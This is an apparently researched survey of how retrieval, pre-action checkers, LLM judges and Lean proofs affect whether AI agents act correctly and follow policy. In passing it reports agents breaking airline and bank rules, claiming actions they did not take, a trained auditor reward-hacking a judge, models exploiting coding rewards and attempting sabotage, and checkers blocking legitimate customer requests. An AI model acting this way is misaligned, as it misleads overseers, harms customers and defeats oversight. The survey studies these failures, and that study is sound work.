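Retrieval helps companies with hundreds of policy documents find the right ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer support at a bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. Tasks required about 19 documents on average, and an agent succeeded only if it left the customer's accounts in exactly the right state. With no documents, the models succeeded in about 2% of tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in about 12% with the whole collection in its prompt, 25.5% when it could search, and 32.7% when the researchers gave it only the documents it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score when given the right documents, at 39.7%. By May 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.5, had raised the best score with search to 37.4%, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026).

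Retrieval clearly caused an improvement here, but even perfect retrieval left most tasks unfinished or wrong. Not all of these failures broke a rule. Some agents, for example, recommended a savings account when another on offer had a higher interest rate. In one case that did involve a rule, an agent saw that the bank was still reviewing a disputed payment. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved the dispute, and many agents took the customer's word and credited the money without checking the dispute's status, which they had access to.

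A single request can also involve several policies. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on such requests in 30 invented company settings. The models mishandled 33.1% of the requests.

Searching can also fail to help when a system already has everything it needs. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested this on contract review at one company. GPT-4.1 checked five non-disclosure agreements against 95 of the company's guidelines, making 475 decisions about compliance. For each decision, it received the full guideline and either the whole contract or only the paragraphs that a search had selected as relevant.

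The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged problems that were real, with recall R, the share of real problems that the model flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the whole contract, the model scored 42.2% to 42.9%, depending on the style of prompt, and its best score with retrieval was 42.5%. Retrieval couldn't add facts to the full contract. It could only remove distracting text, which doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. The model flagged too many problems. In the first contract, with a plain prompt and the full text, it found 81% of the real problems, but only half of those it flagged were real. Retrieval might help more with contracts too long for a model to read in full.

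Malik and colleagues did much better by rewriting the guidelines as explicit conditions. In their example, a contract that protects information disclosed orally must require written confirmation within ten days. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether the contract covers oral disclosures and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A program then combines the answers, so a contract that allows 30 days fails. This system scored 73.7%. (It shares the name PolicyGuard with a model-based checker for customer-service agents, which Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) describe in a paper also called *PolicyGuard*.)

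Part of the gain came from clearer rules, not the program. Adding the rewritten rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and the full system reached 93.4%. But accuracy is a lenient measure here, because most decisions were "compliant" and always giving that answer would have scored 86.5%.

The contracts and guidelines are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the study appeared. The researchers also compared newer models on 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts. Claude Opus 4.6, working from the original guidelines, scored 65.4%, not far below the 70.8% the researchers' system scored with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may therefore need less help turning a vague policy into a definite test.

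## Customer-service agents with a checker before each action

A lawyer can correct a mistaken contract review before anyone signs, but a customer-service agent that can issue refunds or cancel flights changes the company's records during the conversation. A checker therefore has to catch a violation before the agent acts. Researchers can test such checkers on τ²-bench, a set of simulated service tasks from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents.

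### How τ²-bench scores an agent

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulated businesses: an airline, an online shop and a phone company. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools for looking things up and six for changing data, and its prompt contains the airline's policy. A second model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants and knows. In the phone company's tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent must talk the customer through some of the repairs.

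*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that in the airline and retail tasks, an agent succeeds only if it gives the customer all the required information and the database ends in exactly the expected state. In telecom, a program tests only the final state, for example whether the phone has a working connection. These tests are easy to run and repeatable, but the simulation has faults. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made a mistake in 47, including 13 where the mistake made the task impossible. *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions a later release with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks.

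A single score for each task also mixes finishing the task with obeying the policy. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that cancels the ticket breaks a rule and fails. An agent that books a permitted flight in the wrong cabin also fails, but its mistake may have nothing to do with the policy. An agent can even pass after breaking a rule, because the final database doesn't show the steps the agent took. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the flight a customer asked for and books it at once. The customer gets the right flight, but the policy required the agent to wait for confirmation of the itinerary and price.

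Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They had GPT-5 read the records of three models' runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and look for broken rules, false statements about the policy or the customer's data, claims about actions the agent had not taken, and ignored customer requests. GPT-5 found at least one such fault in between 27% and 78% of the successful runs. That range overstates rule-breaking, since an unanswered question also counts as a fault, and it depends on a model's judgement of long conversations.

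Newer models still do poorly under strict scoring. Notes by Lex's *llm agents do not reliably follow company policies* describes a 2026 test by Panavas and colleagues in which a program checked the system's final state against every criterion. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. This score, too, counts unfinished work and broken rules together as failures.

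### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the checker that Kang and colleagues built for customer-service agents, sits between the agent and the database. The agent can look things up freely. When it tries to change something, the software holds the action and sends a second model the proposed action, the conversation so far, the full policy and a checklist for that type of action. A model wrote the checklists from the policy in advance. The second model marks each item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the action. When it blocks an action, it gives one to three sentences of advice, for instance that the agent must first offer travel insurance and ask the customer to confirm the booking. The agent can then follow the advice and try again.

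Kang and colleagues compare PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system made of ordinary program code. ToolGuard examines the details of a proposed action and can look up records, such as when it enforces a limit of five passengers per booking. It can't read the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer agreed to the price. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy as depending on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

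They also prove how much a checker loses by ignoring this history. Let A be the proposed action, H everything that happened before it, and p the probability, given both, that the action complies with the policy. Suppose the checker estimates this probability from A alone, and its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 if the action complies, 0 if it doesn't). Then its lowest possible average error is

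E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

where E means the average over all cases. The first term is uncertainty that would remain even with the full history, and the second is the cost of leaving the history out. Imagine that an agent makes the same booking many times, half of them after the customer has confirmed and half without asking. With the history, the checker could be certain each time, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.25, which is the error of a coin-toss guess. Since every booking looks the same to this checker, it has to allow all of them or block all of them, and either way it will be wrong half the time. More computing power would not help.

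### Violations prevented

Kang and colleagues divided the 50 airline tasks into 24 in which the agent should refuse and 26 in which it should act. They ran three models on every task four times, using the same model as both agent and checker so that a strong checker could not make up for a weak agent. The table shows how many tasks each agent got right in all four trials.

| | Should refuse (24) | Should act (26) | All 50 tasks |
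|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no checker | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no checker | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no checker | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

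With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused correctly every time. Together they got 13 more tasks right than without it, which is very unlikely to be chance. The agents and tasks stayed the same, so the checker caused the improvement.

The last column is misleading on its own. An agent that refused every request would never break the airline's rules, but it would be useless to customers. If refusing is enough to pass the 24 refusal tasks, that agent would still score 48%, as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro without a checker and more than GPT-5.4.

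Having the agent review its own proposed actions helped less than having a separate copy of the model check them. With the same policy and checklist, GPT-5.4 got 20 of the 24 refusal tasks right when it reviewed its own actions, and all 24 when a separate copy did. The separate check added only about one cent and 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4, though it added 45 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benefit almost disappeared outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, PolicyGuard raised the number of fully successful tasks by one out of 114 in retail and by the same amount in telecom. Retail left little room for improvement, since the agent already refused correctly in six of seven tasks. The telecom result is poor evidence about rule-following because telecom tasks are scored only on whether the phone works in the end. Kang and colleagues describe both results as modest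 improvements, but a difference of one task could easily be chance. The evidence that PolicyGuard prevents violations therefore comes from 24 simulated airline tasks, in tests run by its developers.

### Legitimate actions blocked

A checker can prevent violations simply by blocking many actions, but the agent may then complete fewer permitted requests. This was clearest with ToolGuard, which helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one more refusal task but cut the number of tasks on which it acted correctly from 13 to 5. PolicyGuard had no clear overall effect on tasks that required action. The three agents gained seven of these tasks and lost five, meaning that on five permitted requests an agent succeeded every time without the checker but failed at least once with it.

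In the tasks that required action, PolicyGuard blocked 95 of GPT-5.4's 233 attempts to change data, 93 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 255 and 164 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 296. ToolGuard blocked about three quarters of each model's attempts. Some of these blocks were correct, since an agent may try to make a permitted booking before the customer has confirmed it. In one task, PolicyGuard blocked Gemini nine times, partly over unnecessary disclosures, but Gemini still succeeded in all four trials, compared with three without the checker.

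Other blocks were plainly wrong. One customer told Gemini that they confirmed the changes and the payment and asked it to go ahead. The checker blocked the action because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". Gemini completed this task in all four trials without PolicyGuard but only once with it. In another task, the checker required the agent to offer travel insurance again, with its cost and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. Gemini's successes on that task fell from four to two.

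Kang and colleagues traced part of this strictness to the checklists. They compared all 48 checklist items with the policy and found five that required something the policy didn't. One repeated error gave certain passengers three free bags instead of four. The checklists also left out one rule, which forbids changing the cabin once the customer has flown part of the trip. The checker also receives the original policy, so it can correct such errors, but the insurance case shows that it doesn't always do so.

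The researchers tested a simpler version of the checker that had the policy but no checklist. When they hid the conversation from it, GPT-5.4's success rate in single trials rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on the refusal tasks but fell from 26.0% to zero on the tasks that required action. Developers therefore have to measure both kinds of error, because a study that counted only violations would have ranked the checker that couldn't read the conversation above the one that could.

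### The checker needs its own grounding

PolicyGuard also had false passes. In the refusal tasks, the three agents tried to change data 37 times, and the checker blocked 35 of these attempts. Kang and colleagues reviewed the other two and found both invalid. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a gift card's balance as $200, enough to cover a fare difference of $192. The checker accepted this, but the airline's booking software rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed flight HAT352 as available on the date the customer wanted. The checker accepted this too, but the booking software could not find the flight.

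Because the software rejected both actions, the database didn't change, and both tasks count as successes in all four trials. The perfect scores in the table therefore don't reflect two errors that the checker made and the software caught. The software won't always catch such errors because, according to the airline's policy, it doesn't enforce some of the rules and the agent must do so itself.

The checker's instructions were to trust only values that a tool result had confirmed, not customers' claims. This gave some protection when the simulated customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request. GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard still got 21 of the 24 refusal tasks right in all four trials, compared with 18 without it. In the two false passes, however, the unsupported claim came from the agent, and agents' statements are not reliable evidence either. *From Confident Closing to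 Silent Failure* (2026) studies cases on the same benchmark in which agents claim to have completed tasks that they have not.

A checker that reads only the conversation, like a reader who sees an answer without its source, can detect a contradiction but can't verify that the balance is $200. Kang and colleagues suggest having the checker cite the tool result behind each fact, or giving it a tool that can look up records but not change them. ToolGuard already looks up records, so its weaknesses complement those of Kang and colleagues' checker, and a combination of the two would be worth testing. Wu and Gong's Sentinel also gives a checker independent facts, by checking actions against a copy of the organisation's records.

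How the facts are presented to a checker may also matter. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to classify proposed actions on τ-bench, giving them the rule that applied. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 higher on macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, with a short, structured summary of the situation than with the raw conversation.

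PolicyGuard also checks only actions that change data, so an agent that promises a refund without issuing one doesn't trigger it. The Air Canada chatbot made this kind of mistake, and it cost the airline money.

### When a model judges rule-breaking

The airline tasks have a known correct result, so Kang and colleagues could tell when their checker was wrong. Many evaluations of rule-following have no known correct result and rely on a model's verdict instead. Mishra and colleagues tested such verdicts in their own study and found them alarmingly poor.

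The researchers trained a small model as an auditor, rewarding it for the violations it provoked. It plays a customer and tries to lead a flight-booking agent into breaking any of 20 policies. Programs checked for violations of 16 of the policies. The other four seemed to require judgement, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking, so a language model helped judge those.

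Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of the cases involving these four policies by hand and disagreed on only one. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs for the other 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge agreed with the people in 82 cases, or 39.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side reports a violation. Here chance alone would produce agreement in about 34.1% of cases, so

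κ = (0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.08

which is barely above the 0 of pure chance. The judge reported violations in 77% of the cases, compared with 20% for the people. It missed few real violations, but about three quarters of its reports were false. As a checker in front of each action, a judge with this error rate would block 121 of every 165 acceptable ones.

Mishra and colleagues had tested the judge beforehand and found that repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. This consistency did not show that the judge was accurate, because it kept making the same mistakes.

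Training the auditor made the problem worse. With one of the three training methods, the number of confirmation-policy violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training. A program that checked for booking changes made without prior confirmation found none. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so almost nothing needed confirmation. The auditor had been earning rewards for conversations that misled the judge. Anyone who trusted the judge would have concluded that the auditor was getting better at exposing a serious fault in the agent.

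When the researchers scored everything again with programs alone, the best auditors' results fell only from 12 to 11 of the 20 policies, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. The programs may miss subtler violations, and both annotators had worked on the study. The judge's record also doesn't apply directly to PolicyGuard, which uses stronger models and narrower questions. But that record is a good reason to be cautious about figures such as Cao and colleagues' 27% to 78%, and to test any model-based checker against human labels before relying on it.

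### The right answer from a forbidden source

Some rules are much easier to check, because a violation leaves a clear trace in the record of what the agent did. In *VAKRA*, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) gave agents from several developers access to databases and document collections, then tested them on questions about 62 subjects. Some questions came with a policy about which sources the agent could use, such as a ban on documents for questions about movies. The researchers labeled every tool by source type, so a program could check the record for any use of a forbidden source.

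An agent that gives the correct answer after using a forbidden source fails the test. Checking whether the answer is true, or whether its citation supports it, would not reveal the violation. A company might forbid a source because it is confidential or because its licence doesn't cover the intended use. Naik and colleagues don't report how often agents reached a correct answer this way.

Naik and colleagues report how often each agent succeeded when the policy ruled out the only source with the answer. The correct response was for the agent to say that it had no permitted way to answer. Success rates ranged from 2.4% to 17.1%. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model overall, succeeded on 4.9% of these questions, compared with 31.9% of questions without a policy and 40.7% of questions where the policy didn't affect the answer. The three sets contain different questions, but the gap is still large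 enough to matter. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest rate, didn't recognise that the policy had made the questions unanswerable and answered anyway.

The rates don't separate agents that broke the rule by using the forbidden source from agents that avoided it and invented an answer. Inventing an answer is a correctness error that a ban on sources can't prevent. A company could prevent the rule-breaking without a model judge by having a program block each request to a forbidden source. The agent would still need to abstain when no permitted source has the answer.

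## Calculations, programs and proofs that a machine can check

Programs can check many calculations, pieces of software and mathematical proofs. The checker removes some of the wrong ones, so the accepted outputs are more often correct even though the model that produced them is no better. Similarly, a program that blocks every request to a forbidden source makes a system obey the ban without changing the agent.

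### How filtering raises correctness

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct before any check, s the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and f its false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Out of 100 outputs, 100p are correct, and 100ps of those pass. The other 100(1 − p) are wrong, and 100(1 − p)f of those pass as well. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

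ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, 93% of the accepted outputs are correct. On a hard task that the model gets right only 1% of the time, the same checker accepts about ten wrong outputs for every correct one.

| Correct before the check | Wrong outputs accepted (f) | Accepted outputs that are correct |
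|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

On the hard task, a system that retries until the checker accepts an output will need about nine attempts, and that output will still be wrong 91% of the time. Only a lower false-pass rate or a better model makes the accepted outputs more reliable.

The false-pass rate can also rise after someone has measured it, if developers use the check as a training reward and the model learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to exploit the rewards in real coding environments. Some of those models later behaved badly in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Training a model against a weak check can therefore lead to more rule-breaking as well as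 more errors.

### Proofs in Lean

Formal proof brings the false-pass rate close to zero. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and the computer checks every step. The most popular tool for this is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the proof must supply a whole number that plays the part of k for n². That number is 2k² + 2k, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions. The check is the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the proof, and however many attempts failed first.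 Other programs can recheck the finished proof, which guards against faults in the kernel.

A Lean file can still contain loopholes. The software company noze lists several in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The word "sorry" marks a step as unproved, and anything that depends on that step is then unproved too. An author can add new axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Some commands let the compiler do part of the checking, so readers must trust much more code than the kernel. Anyone can search a file for these loopholes. The company found none in the main files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten problems had been open for at least a decade and that all the results came with Lean proofs.

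Until recently, the main obstacle was the time people needed to translate proofs into code that Lean can check. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) starts from a rule of thumb that translating an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours per page, and supposes that a research paper takes 20 times as long per page. By that estimate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI checked it in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and hours of computing aren't equivalent to hours of human work, but the process clearly takes far less time than it did.

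### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release included results without Lean proofs. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. The company found the errors in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

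Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The results that failed in the three withdrawn papers very probably had none, because Lean rejects an argument that works only with the wrong sign. Commenting on the withdrawals, Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first.

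Townsend's proposal to publish only verified papers would have kept out the sign error, but it would also have delayed more than half of the results. In the formula, f would have been close to zero and s much lower. OpenAI instead published everything, labeled the collection as raw research data, and left the remaining checks to mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some to contain errors that may be serious, and he is worried about the papers without Lean proofs. Mathematicians may find few verified papers in their own field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts related to number theory and found only one with a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

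OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 papers, 2.4% of the release. This isn't an error rate for the unverified papers, because it counts only the problems found in the first day or so, and some of the revisions were minor. Comparing error rates between the verified and unverified papers wouldn't measure the effect of Lean, since the easier results may have been the first to get Lean proofs. The reason to trust the verified papers is how Lean's kernel works.

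### Proofs about software

A proof can also show that a program has a certain property. In 2009 researchers completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. Few developers could put that much work into a proof, but models may reduce the work required, as they have in mathematics. Attempting a proof can also improve the software by exposing bugs, because the proof fails wherever the program lacks the property.

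A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. Suppose someone proves that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. This is much stronger than an ordinary test, which checks only some of those files. But the proof doesn't cover larger files or show that the program displays the right picture, because a program can produce a wrong result without any memory error.

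### Proving something other than what was wanted

A formal proof shows that an output meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification matches what people wanted. A recent dispute in mathematical physics is about this difference. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It described the result as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A group of physicists examined the proof for OpenAI and affirmed the result. They mainly checked that the theorem in Lean matched the claims in words, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department.

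An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the theorem is not the one the prize requires. The official description of the problem excludes existence shown by compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations must have at least one limit, but it may reveal little about that limit's properties. The description allows such an argument if other techniques establish those properties, and the post argues that OpenAI hasn't done enough of this. The proof is correct, but Lean can't settle this disagreement, which is about how to interpret the wording of the description.

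Authors can prevent this kind of confusion by stating exactly what they have proved. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, includes a project that disproves a version of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to the project's description, its theorem is weaker than the one in a standard test collection, which requires the number of pairs to reach n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Both proofs pass the kernel, and a reader told only that the conjecture was "disproved in Lean" couldn't tell which result was meant.

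A proof checker also can't detect violations of rules that aren't part of the theorem. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute, because the proof would be equally valid whichever side is right.

### When a model writes the test

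The specification is least trustworthy when the model being tested helps write it. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a system in which a model splits a mathematics problem into parts, an ordinary program checks the parts, and the model combines them into an answer. The program passed all 42 of its own test cases. But over three runs on 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while a model working alone solved all 20 every time.

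Yin traced the failures to what the checker had been given. In some cases the model had split the problem wrongly, so the program checked the wrong parts. In others the answer changed after the last check, or the program confirmed a condition that the model had stated incorrectly. The experiment doesn't show that checking made the answers worse, because the system also forced the model to split up problems it could solve whole. The model alone scored 20 out of 20, so even a perfect checker could not have raised its accuracy on this set.

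The program also passed three wrong answers in one run, all because it hadn't tried a value that the answer left out or wrongly included. This is a general weakness of checking an answer by substitution. For the equation x³ − x = 0, putting 1 back in confirms that 1 is a solution, but it doesn't reveal that 0 and −1 are missing. One of Yin's problems had the answers 0 and 2, the model gave only 2, and the check passed. A program that solved the equation and compared the complete sets of solutions exposed the omission. That works for equations a program can solve, but no similar method can show that a medical diagnosis or a legal argument has left nothing out.

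#### Timetables for an operating theatre

*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to timetable 36 operations in a hospital where all the operating rooms shared a single robotic scope. The agent wrote one program to produce the timetable and another to check it. Both programs ignored that two rooms can't use the scope at once, so the check accepted an impossible timetable. Running the check again would never have found the error, because the same misreading caused the mistakes in both programs. A checker's mistakes do little harm if they are unrelated to the mistakes in the output.

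Ma and colleagues built VERAS to avoid such failures. It checks the proposed timetable instead of trusting the agent's program. Ready-made checks test the timetable against the constraints in the task description. A separate copy of the model, which isn't given the earlier work, then looks for requirements that these checks don't cover. The agent repairs any faults and tries to improve the timetable, and the system discards a revision if the checks show that it has broken something.

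VERAS passed 46 of the 107 tasks in ORAgentBench using GPT-5.4, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex had passed 38 with the same model. To pass, a plan had to satisfy every constraint and also be reasonably good, for instance in cost. The gain is promising but uncertain. If the two scores came from independent sets of tasks, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Ma and colleagues also used results on the same 107 tasks while developing VERAS, took the Codex score from an earlier publication, and didn't give the two systems equal amounts of computation.

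They then switched off one part of VERAS at a time on six of the hard tasks.

| Version | Tasks passed | Average quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 5 of 6 | 0.62 |
| Without the separate reviewer | 0 of 6 | 0.05 |
| Without the ready-made checks | 3 of 6 | 0.47 |
| Without the repair stage | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Without discarding harmful revisions | 2 of 6 | 0.41 |

The comparison favours the complete system, so this evidence for every part is weaker than it looks. The complete system's results come from the original run, in which it passed 5 of these 6 hard tasks but only 7 of the other 28. That run went well on these 6, whether through skill or luck, and the complete system might have passed fewer if it had attempted them afresh, as each reduced version had to. In another of the paper's tests, which involved moving work between two data centres, one run of VERAS beat Codex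 by about 10% and another did worse than Codex.

The result for the separate reviewer is less likely to be due to chance. Even if the complete system's true success rate on these tasks were only 50%, an equally good version would fail all six only once in 64 attempts. The other three differences could easily be due to chance. The reviewer probably helps because it reads the task description afresh, although it is a copy of the same model and may misread the description in the same way.

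### When the tool itself is wrong

Agents rely on calculators, equation solvers and code analysers to ground their answers, but these tools can also be wrong. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible false one. For instance, a tool might return 88/5 instead of 16 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, or give only one of a quadratic equation's two solutions. The researchers compared agents that had no extra check, agents that had to reconsider every answer before submitting it, and agents that could choose to consult a fresh copy of the model or verify the result by a different method.

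| Correct answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True tool results, no extra check | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (31 of 31) |
| One false result, no extra check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| One false result, had to reconsider | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| One false result, could ask a fresh copy | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| One false result, could use another method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

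Making the agents reconsider removed all the errors. The improvement is unlikely to be chance for Haiku (p = 0.008), and the evidence is a little weaker for Sonnet (p = 0.06). Each model wrongly distrusted a true result in only one of 31 problems. Optional checks helped much less, mainly because the agents seldom used them. They consulted the fresh copy in 7 of 54 cases and the other method in 19 of 55. When they did check, they nearly always got the right answer, but they may have checked mainly when something already looked wrong.

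The perfect scores probably overstate what reconsidering would achieve in practice. The false result appeared only once, so an agent that repeated the request got the true value, whereas a tool with a real bug would have returned the false value again. Agents got the true value this way in 11 of the 55 cases in which they had to reconsider. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. A model that can't do a calculation by itself has much less to compare the tool's result with.

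Models also trust some tool results more than others. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied this with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw corrected. Models judged whether a function was vulnerable with the help of notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, and others were invented statements that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. Because only the notes changed and the code stayed the same, the design gives good evidence about how the notes affected the models' judgements.

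True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the main comparison, which could be chance. False assurances were harmful because they suggest to a model that there is nothing left to do. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they reduced the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's chat model detected by 11 points, and the share fell by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

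The way a system presents true results can also affect a model's accuracy. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, DeepSeek's model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers turned the notes into a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list.

Telling models to treat the analyser's assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. They had more success when the model first compared each note with the code in a separate step, saw which notes had failed, and then judged the function. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to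 chance.

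## Why better behaviour in verifiable systems need not be caused by verifiability

Many comparisons changed several things at once, unlike Liu and Gao's test of an analyser's notes. The table lists what the main studies varied, what they kept the same and whether the results show causation.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Outcome | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow | Search, rule training and choice among eight replies, all together | Original language model | Correctness, rule violations | Only for the whole package |
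| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card | Web browsing | Model, questions | Correctness | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues, HalluHard | Web search | Model, questions | Mostly support | Yes |
| Magesh and colleagues, legal products | Whole products | Questions | Correctness, support | No |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, law students | Random access to whole products | Assignments | Quality, hallucinations | For the product, not for retrieval |
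| Worledge and colleagues, debt cases | Random access to an assistant | Type of case, time limit | Correct decisions | For the assistant, not for its citations |
| EBU, news answers | Whole products | Questions | Accuracy, sourcing | No |
| An and colleagues, harmful requests | Wikipedia paragraphs and the instruction to use them | Model, requests | Content-rule violations | Yes, for the two together |
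| Indira Saravanan and Fraser, harmful requests | Documents | Model, requests | Correctness, harmfulness | Yes |
| Wu and Gong, office assistant | General rules in the prompt | Models, requests, records | Policy violations | Yes |
| Barbieri and colleagues, security plans | Policy text in the prompt | Model, incidents | Policy violations | Yes, in opposite directions for two models |
| Kang and colleagues, airline agent | Checker before each action | Agent, tasks | Correct refusals, correct actions | Yes for refusals, no clear effect on actions |

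In studies that changed one thing at a time, search usually made answers more correct, but documents on a harmful subject made many models less safe.

### No study of many systems

The claim that verifiable systems behave better is about systems in general, so a direct test would score many systems for verifiability and relate that score to both correctness and rule violations. No such study seems to exist, and the closest two, *AgentLTL* and *ScientistOne* (both 2026), are not very close.

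In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited five systems that do computing research and write papers about it. All five ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the underlying model can't explain differences in their results. Each system wrote 15 papers, and for 12 of them the researchers could rerun the code and compare the result with the score the paper reported.

| System | Invented references | Reported scores confirmed | Papers whose code broke the task's rules |
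|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 |
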